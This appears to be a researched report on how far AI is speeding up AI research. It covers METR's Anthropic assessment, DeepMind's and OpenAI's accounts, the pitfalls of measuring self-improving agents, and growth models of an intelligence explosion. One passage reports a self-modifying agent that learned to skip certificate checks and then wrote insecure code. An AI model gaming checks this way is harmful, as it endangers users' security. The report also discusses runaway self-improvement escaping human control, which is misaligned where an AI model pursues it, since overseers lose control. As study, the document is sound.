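M is the increase in code output, β is the share of time that coding took before AI, and U is the increase in a researcher's total output. With Anthropic's 8-fold increase in code output, U is 2.83 if coding took half the time, and about 2.3 if it took the 40% used above. The 2.3 is more than the ceiling of 1.67 but far less than 8.

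Kwa also argues against the strict ceiling. If coding took up half of engineers' time and every project needed a fixed mix of code and other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would still take as long as before, but Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much.

They may have produced a lot of code that wasn't worth much, though. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. To correct for this, Kwa tries dividing the 8-fold increase by 1.83, which leaves about 4.4. In a version of his model where AI helps less with the most important code, researchers then produce 1.84 to 2.08 times as much as before. Engineers also build things they would not have written by hand, such as a web page for watching their agents, and some may do so simply because they enjoy it. Allowing for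 all this, his central estimate is about 2.5.

AI progress would speed up by less than researchers' output, because it also depends on computing power for experiments. Kwa uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, researchers getting 2.83 times as much done would make progress 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace, they would need to get about 3.5 times as much done.

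### How METR estimated the speed-up

Another approach is to measure how quickly the models improve, rather than study the code. METR did this from August to October 2026 with access to Anthropic's internal data, and published the results in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

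The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the latest unreleased internal models. He thinks that with public models alone, one could still argue that ability jumped once and then improved at the old rate.

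The estimate also depends on the method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also considered the interviews and the other internal data, and judges overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

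The qualifier "well-specified" is important because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and it's uncertain how far the result applies to messier work (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace is now 2.0 times the old one, it would have been 1.2 times the old one without AI. AI would then have raised the pace by a factor of 1.67, which is the largest speedup possible in the example above if coding took no time. Since checking the code still takes time, AI is probably either helping with more than coding or changing how researchers work.

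The 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Progress can speed up for other reasons, and METR thinks some of them probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are a new kind of model rather than a faster way of doing research. METR is confident, however, that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration.

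Companies also use compute to test research ideas, not only to train the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute. In Greenblatt's formula, if AI doubles the research labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only a little over half of the growth. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. The disagreement is partly about whether to credit AI with the growth from the extra compute, since by his own argument the company would have had less reason to buy it without AI.

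Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other AI developers. The removed material includes forecasts for future models and an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it lists the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

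METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not have settled the argument. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a large acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding. Davidson (2026) stresses in *Updates from METR report* that whether a speed-up of this size would cause further speed-ups is a separate question.

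### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways of meeting it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. The doubling can be either observed or expected, but it must be plausible that AI doing research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

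Anthropic's own assessment changed quickly over the year. In April 2026 it described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI, and as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. In August its public risk report still put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR was allowed to read, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

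METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they hadn't. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses the later, public assessment to argue that Anthropic has now crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the project and didn't see the redacted evidence.

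On November 2, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. On November 9, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than "what we have observed from current models". The last two statements don't conflict, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

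It makes sense to let expectations count, because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is months old. In its November 2 filing, Anthropic admitted that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a measurement, and Zinner notes that Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. The announcement is therefore strong evidence of what the company believes, but adds little to METR's evidence about how fast its research is going now.

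Under the policy's "eyes on everything" plan for this stage, Anthropic would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by both its staff and its models.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to the news site Decrypt, AI was writing most of the company's production code, but its internal index of model capabilities kept rising at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and investment in the organisation.

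DeepMind's 88% and Anthropic's 90% could both be true of the same company, because Anthropic's figure measures who wrote the code and DeepMind's measures whether a person was involved at all. Work in which an engineer tells an agent what to build and corrects it once would count toward both figures. Neither measures how much time the person spent.

In late November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He used the term for AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and improve the next ones. Anthropic's definition is much stricter, requiring an AI to do all of the work alone. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*,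 adds that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the loop could run by itself and said people would continue to oversee it.

That definition resolves most of the apparent contradiction, because AI can be a major help while a capability index rises no faster than before. If advances keep getting harder, as Srikanth and colleagues argue, that help may be keeping the rate from falling. Kavukcuoglu was also partly explaining how often the company releases models. It released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, mostly after the October report, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

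A sudden change after October is unlikely to explain the difference between the two accounts, because the company must have been developing at least some of those models when it wrote the report. The report credited Argon's unusually good score to compute and organisation, while Kavukcuoglu gave AI's help as a major reason for the recent gains in general. All three may have contributed. The report is the better evidence for the period up to October, because its conclusion comes from an index and a count of code changes, while his is a broad judgement in an interview.

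DeepMind's steady trend shows that a company can have AI write most of its code without its models improving any faster, as the coding calculation suggests. The trend doesn't refute METR's finding, which concerns another company's models on a different index.

### OpenAI's targets

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of graphics chips by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely at these goals.

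These are statements of intent and don't include a measure of how much faster research would go. An intern works on questions someone else has chosen, much as today's agents do, while a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether an answer is convincing. Researchers often call this ability taste. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that Anthropic, in its June essay, named taste and alignment as the parts of the work that are still hardest for AI.

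## How much of the measured improvement is recursive

A company can't rerun a year of its research without AI, but researchers can rerun a small self-modifying agent as often as they can afford to. They rarely do so in a way that would show whether the agent's improvement is recursive. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which describe their own system as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 26 claim that the improvement procedure itself got better. Only four of the 26 ran a swap test, which compares an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point on the same budget.

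### The systems side by side

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes MetaRSI-v1, one of the systems with a swap test. It has separate procedures for writing training data, editing the scaffold and retraining the model's weights. A scheduler chooses which procedure to run next and can rewrite each procedure's instructions. Another agent revises the scheduler after each term, which is a full run on a fixed budget. In the main experiments, a single small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fills all these roles.

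| System | What it may edit | What stays fixed | How researchers measured improvement | Separate test of better improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Its improver program | Model, scoring, loop that starts each round | Scores of the programs it improves | Partly: one later improver against the first, on five tasks |
| Gödel Agent | Its solver and its own improvement code | Scoring; the model, in the restricted version | Separate test questions | No |
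| SICA | Agent code, prompts, tools | Model, scoring, rule of editing the best agent | 50 SWE-bench tasks, also used for selection | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent code | Model, diagnosis step, scoring, choice of parents | SWE-bench and Polyglot | Indirectly: a run with a fixed modifier |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Agent code | Model, scoring, choice of parents | SWE-bench, Polyglot, some new tasks | No |
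| Mendel Gödel Machine | Agent code | Model, scoring, choice of parents, types of edit | Search tasks and new benchmarks | No |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | Model, scoring, usually choice of parents | New tasks in several kinds of work | Yes: improvement@50, against a weak first version |
| AIDE² | Inner research agent | Outer agent, models, scoring, acceptance rule | Hidden scores and four outside benchmarks | Yes, with an inconclusive result |
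| RSI-Env | Scaffold and model weights | Host Controller, time limits | Benchmarks matched to each goal | No |
| MetaRSI-v1 | Training data, scaffold, weights, and the policies that change them | Scoring, release rule, budget | Reserved tasks from four benchmarks | Yes: old and new improver from the same start |
| AI companies | Models, training code, tools | No strict boundary; people choose goals and judge results | Capability indexes, counts of code | No |

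### What each kind of test can show

A higher final score shows that the last agent is better than the first at the tested work, provided the test tasks played no part in choosing that agent. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that 60% of the 90 studies used such tasks, as did 45% of a random sample that a person coded more strictly. Even on such tasks, a fixed program that proposes enough edits can produce the same rise. The rise in a single run may also be luck, and only 22% of the studies ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results independently of the search.

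An ablation with a fixed modifier, like the one for the Darwin Gödel Machine, measures how much a whole run gains when the modifier can change. But after a few rounds, the fixed and changing modifiers are working on different agents. One may do better because it is a better modifier or because its agents have become easier to improve.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate the difficulty with two agents that both score zero. Any improver gains 10 points with agent A and 80 with agent B. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally able. The hyperagents' first paper reviewer was like agent B, since it scored zero but needed only a formatting fix to reach about 50%. If each improver edits only its own agent, more runs can't show whether the later improver was better or its agent was easier to improve. Showing that requires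 testing different improvers on the same agent. Improvement@k does this, so a higher value is direct evidence that a meta agent is better at improving task agents.

Testing on new tasks helps rule out gains that depend on one benchmark. If an improver, and not just a finished agent, still works in a new field, it has learned something about improving. The hyperagents' meta agents, for example, still worked when they were moved from paper review to grading mathematics.

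Repeated gains at a fixed cost come closest to what people mean by compounding, but they are hard to interpret without a swap test. Suppose three rounds cost $1,000 each and add 2, 3 and 4 points. The improver may be getting better, or the agent may have reached a stage where improvements are easier to find. Falling gains are just as ambiguous, because the benchmark may be running out of unsolved tasks within the agent's reach.

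MetaRSI-v1 has both kinds of evidence. After the first term, the researchers made two copies of the improved system and ran the original improver on one and the revised improver on the other, with the same budget. The original added an average of 4.9 points across four benchmarks and five runs, and the revised one added 7.2. This is good evidence that the revision helped.

The researchers continued both paths to a fifth term, bringing the totals to 20.7 and 26.2 points. *MetaRSI / RSI2* calls this compounding, but the gain per term fell on both paths, from 4.9 to 0.7 points and from 7.2 to 1.4. The revised path's lead per term also shrank, from 2.3 points to 0.7. By the later terms, the two paths involved different systems with less room to improve, so those terms are not a clean comparison of the improvers.

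### What would settle the question

In a decisive test, researchers would save the improver at several generations, say 0, 20 and 40. They would give each version the same starting agents and total budget, then score the resulting agents on fresh tasks. They would then repeat the entire experiment, including the runs that produced the improvers.

If the three improvers add 5 points each, the system has been improving its agents without getting better at improving them. Gains of 5, 8 and 9 points would mean that it got better at this, but by less each time. With gains of 5, 8 and 13, it would have got better by more each time, at least over those generations. The four requirements for AIDE² include equal budgets and fresh tasks, but not this comparison across generations.

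Equal total cost is hard to arrange because developing a better improver costs money. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting two results. The first compares the improvers on equal budgets from the moment they start work. The second includes the cost of finding and testing the new improver, spread over the number of times it is used.

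Suppose a new improver costs $20,000 to develop and then achieves for $4,000 what the old one achieves for $6,000. It saves $2,000 per use, so it takes ten uses to recover its development cost. MetaRSI-v1 kept the cost of revising the improver in a separate budget, so its 2.3-point advantage measures how much better the revised improver is, not whether the gain justifies the cost of the revision. The same applies to Evo², a system that trains the model proposing its scaffold edits. Its evaluation compared the trained model with an untrained one in an otherwise identical system, but left out the cost of training.

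### Luck in picking the winner

Suppose a search produces 80 agents, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on 60 tasks. The standard error of a score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

Suppose 80 agents each have a true success rate of 50% and are scored on 60 tasks. The standard error of each score is about 6.5 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of the agents will score between 43.5% and 56.5%. On average, the highest of the 80 scores will be about 66%, which is 16 points, or 2.4 standard errors, above the true rate. On 60 new tasks, that agent's expected score would be 50% again.

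The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise on SWE-bench is too large to come only from luck in picking the best score. About 41 of its 80 attempts produced a working agent. If all of them had been as good as the first agent, which scored 20%, the best score on 60 tasks would have been about 31%. The actual winner scored 50% on 200 tasks. Luck matters more for small differences, such as the two-task gap between the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

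Counting accepted changes has the same problem. If a system accepts every version that beats the current best, and no version is really better, the second version still has a one-in-two chance of scoring higher than the first. The third has a one-in-three chance of being the best so far, and so on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that 99 useless proposals would produce 4.2 accepted changes on average.

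AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 rewrites, not far above the number expected from luck alone. The size of its gain is more convincing. Its best grade rose by 0.075, whereas luck alone would have raised it by about 0.018 if a grade's standard error was 0.007, the top of the range that Srikanth and colleagues treat as noise.

Researchers can estimate the effect of luck by running the same loop with shuffled feedback, or by scoring an unchanged agent many times. They can also use stricter rules for accepting changes. One such rule, REUSE, limits the errors that build up when a system keeps using the same test. In live experiments, the share of false acceptances was zero with REUSE, compared with up to 20.7% under existing methods.

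### Unequal computing cost

Testing more agents tends to raise the best score by luck alone. In the example above, the best of 20 equally good agents would score about 62% and the best of 80 about 66%, so a system with four times the budget would seem four points better. Extra attempts also produce more real improvements, even if the quality of each proposal stays the same. Both effects can raise the score without the system getting better at making improvements.

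Pu and colleagues cite a study in which evolving agent programs could lose their advantage over simple search when both had comparable feedback and computing budgets. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed modifier did not match budgets in this way, since the full run cost more than twice as much as the run with the fixed modifier.

### Faults in the benchmark

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value as a test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had tried to remove such tests when it created the benchmark in 2024.

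Self-modifying agents usually keep the same model throughout, so memorized solutions can raise the scores of both the first agent and the last. Memorization can still distort the measured gain, because a better file editor may help the model write out a repair it remembers without helping it repair anything new. Faulty tests can also distort the gain, for example by requiring a function name that the issue report never mentions. A search that tries many agents may then favour one that happens to choose such names, and its higher score wouldn't mean that it repairs code better.

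A bad benchmark can also cause lasting damage. In an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026), described by Pu and colleagues, a hyperagent's coding benchmark included tasks with self-signed security certificates, which programs normally refuse to trust. The meta agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

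### Gains from scaffolds and gains from models

Three of the systems started from very different scores on SWE-bench Verified, largely because they used models from different years. The last column gives the share of the starting agent's failures that the best agent avoided.

| System and model | Starting agent | Best agent | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 38% |
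| Huxley-Gödel Machine, GPT-5 mini | 53.2% | 61.4% | 8.2 | 18% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% | 10.0 | 32% |

An agent using GPT-5 mini and only a command line scored slightly higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did after 80 rounds of rewriting. The starting score rose by 48 points from the first row of the table to the last, more than any of the searches added. The comparison is rough because the tasks and starting agents differed and newer models may have seen more of the benchmark in training.

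Scaffold changes still help better models. In another experiment with MetaRSI-v1, six leading models each improved their own scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Their average score started at 80.0%, and one term raised it by 7.3 points, with gains for all six. *MetaRSI / RSI2* compares this with a gain of 8.3 points for the small Qwen model, but that figure includes retraining. Scaffold changes alone raised Qwen's score by 5.8 points, from 23.6%. Scaffold changes thus removed about 37% of the leading models' failures but only 8% of Qwen's. The leading models also wrote the changes themselves, so they may have gained more because they were better at improving scaffolds.

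The next two terms added only 2.8 and 1.2 points. The four strongest models finished between 93.6% and 94.7%, which left little for a better scaffold to improve.

One reason for such limits is that scaffold changes may mostly help a model do reliably what it can already do some of the time. Pu and colleagues cite experiments in which a better scaffold beat a larger model on the first attempt but could fall behind when both had many attempts. Suppose a scaffold raises a smaller model's chance of solving a task from 30% to 60%. Even with the old scaffold, the model would have a 97% chance of solving the task at least once in ten independent attempts. A larger model might also solve tasks that the smaller one never can.

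An old scaffold's usefulness to a better model also depends on what the scaffold contains. A better model may no longer need reminders to reason carefully, but it still needs a tool to run a program's tests. This fits the Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer results, in which the scaffold from the SWE-bench run, which had better editing tools, also helped a newer model.

*Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a related test, in which a new model takes over an evolved scaffold and the system continues to improve it. The test measures how much the score rises after the handover. To find out whether the inherited scaffold was worth keeping, researchers would also need to start the new model with a plain scaffold.

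### No kind of edit wins everywhere

Most of these results come from coding. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) compares several ways of improving an agent, including the paper's own system, RSEA, on non-coding tasks. RSEA keeps the agent's model frozen and adds three texts to its prompt: a general strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of step-by-step procedures. In each round, the model reads logs of its attempts and rewrites all three. The new texts replace the best ones so far only if they score higher on separate validation tasks. If no version beats the agent without added texts, the texts stay empty. The rewriting procedure never changes, so RSEA is repeated optimization despite the "recursive" in its name.

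The table compares the methods on household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), customer service for a shop (τ-bench) and online shopping (WebShop). On each benchmark, all methods used the same model.

| Method and what it edits | ALFWorld | τ-bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, the plain agent | 64.6% | 41.7% | 0.429 |
| GEPA: the prompt | 63.9% | 41.7% | 0.415 |
| AWM: procedures from successful attempts | 65.4% | 51.7% | 0.460 |
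| ACE: a growing list of advice | 66.9% | 40.0% | 0.453 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet: notes rewritten during use | 70.7% | 36.7% | 0.136 |
| RSEA: strategy, skills and playbook | 69.3% | 40.0% | 0.437 |

Dynamic Cheatsheet, which keeps its new notes without checking them on validation tasks, scored highest on ALFWorld and lowest on τ-bench and WebShop. AWM scored highest on those two but hardly helped on ALFWorld. Either method could have looked like the best if only one benchmark had been tested.

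Nguyen and colleagues call RSEA the strongest method on ALFWorld among those that try each task once, although Dynamic Cheatsheet scored slightly higher. RSEA's lead over the plain agent is statistically significant, but the difference between RSEA and Dynamic Cheatsheet isn't. On a fourth benchmark, GAIA, which tests agents on general research questions, RSEA answered one fewer of the 30 questions than the plain agent. RSEA's gain on ALFWorld came with a 7-billion-parameter model, while the other benchmarks used a 30-billion-parameter one. The larger model may have needed less advice, or the other tasks may have suited RSEA less.

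The WebShop results also give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Every rewrite failed validation there, so RSEA was identical to the plain agent, yet the two scored 0.437 and 0.429.

In another test, on ALFWorld, the researchers chose the best version using the same tasks that had guided the rewriting. It scored 100% on those tasks and 66.7% on new ones. When they chose with separate validation tasks instead, the score on new tasks was 67.3%. Separate validation therefore made almost no difference to the agent's performance on new tasks, but the 100% score obtained without it overstated that performance by about 33 percentage points.

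### What the surveys conclude

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. They also find that existing studies don't establish "unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement".

*What Improves, Who Drives It* similarly treats the results from MetaRSI-v1 and AIDE² as evidence about particular settings. Pu and colleagues consider the comparisons for hyperagents and Evo² the strongest evidence that a revised improver helps. They also point out that researchers have tested improvers mainly for gains in ability, and much less for whether safety limits and human control survive the changes.

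Another survey, covered in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, sorts systems into five levels by how much of their own development they direct. People still lead most of the work at the lower levels. The scale measures independence rather than acceleration, since a system could run without people and still improve more slowly every year.

Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Today's systems use automatic tests for much of that work, but people still choose the tests.

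The evidence is also very new. The search by Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 173 papers that had appeared by 17 October 2026, 106 of them since the start of September. Few teams have had time to repeat one another's experiments or follow an improver through many generations.

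## The case for an intelligence explosion

The self-modifying agents tested so far mostly improved for a while and then levelled off. People who expect an intelligence explosion usually have a larger loop in mind, in which AI takes over the research that produces new AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI can do AI research.
2. Better AI does this research better or faster, or can run in more copies.
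3. The returns don't shrink too fast. Each advance adds enough research effort to make up for the next one being harder to find.
4. Nothing outside the loop stops it before AI reaches superintelligence.

If all four are true, AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human ability. The first two aren't enough by themselves, because if the third is false, AI could do all AI research and still improve more slowly every year.

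### Good, Yudkowsky and Forethought

I. J. Good started with a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work, so by definition it would be better than people at designing machines. He thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some necessary input runs short.

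The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the missing step the "proportionality thesis". It states that, among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Suppose the thesis is false, and the first system designs one that is 10% better than itself, which can only design one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations followed, no system would be more than about 21% better than the first.

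Yudkowsky treats this step as a question about returns on investment and compares it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average, and grows if it leads to more than one. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

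The chain reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on both the length of each cycle and the return per cycle. An AI that can improve by rewriting its own software has a short cycle, because it doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory.

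Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In the "intelligence fizzle", the gain from intellectual work grows only with the logarithm of the work done. If 1,000 units of work bring a gain of 9.97 units, reinvesting that gain raises the total gain only to 9.98. In the "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up economic growth gradually, because each AI contributes only a small part of the world's research. In the "intelligence explosion", an AI reinvests its gains quickly and with high returns.

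Yudkowsky defends the third outcome partly by pointing to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence apparently didn't require exponentially more natural selection. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make such changes to itself. Yudkowsky calls the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified". It is also only indirect evidence about AI, since a change that is easy for natural selection may be hard for an engineer. He concludes that nobody understands intelligence well enough to calculate its k the way Fermi could calculate k for uranium.

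In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought published a more specific version of the argument, asking whether AI that automates AI research could cause an intelligence explosion through better software alone, without more chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call this software loop the classic one and describe two others, which involve chip design and chip manufacturing.

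*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) also focuses on software, because a company can start using a better AI almost immediately, while better chips usually take years to reach data centres. Eth, Davidson, and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI are among the paper's co-authors.

### A workforce of AI researchers

The first premise is already partly true, since AI writes most of the code at some AI companies and leads some of Anthropic's research. AI is also getting better at deciding what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete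 in hours or days.

Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because the research takes place mainly on computers, many of its results are easy to measure, and AI companies have more data about it than anyone else. The length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continued, by mid-2028 AI could handle projects that take an expert several months. The trend is a weaker guide to work whose success is hard to measure, such as choosing a research direction.

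The second premise is easier to support, because a company can run many copies of an AI as soon as it has one. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, while leading AI companies employ only thousands.

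This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need about as many tokens as today's models and cost about as much to run. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all of this computing power for research, leaving none for its customers. Even with a tenth of it, the AI workforce would be far larger than the human one.

### The growth model

Whether such a workforce would keep speeding up depends on the third premise. Economists use a simple model of research to study this:

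dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of AI software. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Dividing dA/dt by A gives the growth rate, E^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they are only 41% faster, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays constant, the growth rate of A halves each time A doubles.

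Now suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Research labour is then proportional to A, because software that is twice as good provides twice as much labour. Replacing E with A gives:

growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because it adds labour, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, is exponential if r equals 1, and slows down if r is below 1. When λ is 1, r is also the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

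This r differs from Yudkowsky's k. In a reactor with a constant k above 1, the reaction grows exponentially, which corresponds to r = 1 here. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the same equation but uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Ord's r is also above 1 exactly when growth accelerates, but its value usually differs from that of the r used here.

For an example, let λ be 1 and let the first doubling of A take 12 months. Ten doublings raise A about a thousandfold.

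| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 16 days | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 4 months | 75 months |
| 1 | 100% | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.7 | 135% | 14 years | 53 years |

Small differences in r have large effects over ten doublings, but the acceleration can be gradual. At r = 1.2, the first five doublings take four years, and by then software is improving 1.8 times as fast as at the start. Someone watching the yearly figures might take this for an ordinary period of good progress. At r = 2, software would be improving 5.7 times as fast as at the start after five doublings.

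The model can't be right indefinitely, because at r = 2 it implies that A becomes infinite after 41 months. It may fail well before then, because the tenth doubling takes 16 days and a large training run can take three months or more. For A to double that fast, AI would have to find improvements that don't require training a new AI model from scratch.

### Estimates of r

If software efficiency and the research effort behind it have both grown steadily, researchers can estimate r by dividing the first growth rate by the second. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses figures for AI labs in which software efficiency grew about threefold a year and labour about 2.3-fold. The continuous growth rates are 1.1 and 0.85, so counting only labour would give an r of about 1.3. Counting computing power as a separate research input brings the paper's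 estimate below 1.

For their main estimates, Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three areas of AI research and measured labour by the number of people publishing papers. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals include values both above and below 1, so the data for those areas are compatible with either accelerating or slowing growth.

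Chan and colleagues use the averages of these central estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) to calculate how quickly progress could speed up. Each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. After about 17 months, AI would be improving ten times as fast as today.

That result depends on λ and β separately as well as on their ratio. With the same r of about 1.4 but λ at 1, progress would take about 23 months to reach ten times today's pace. Both figures assume that AI already does all the research, r stays the same and nothing else holds progress back.

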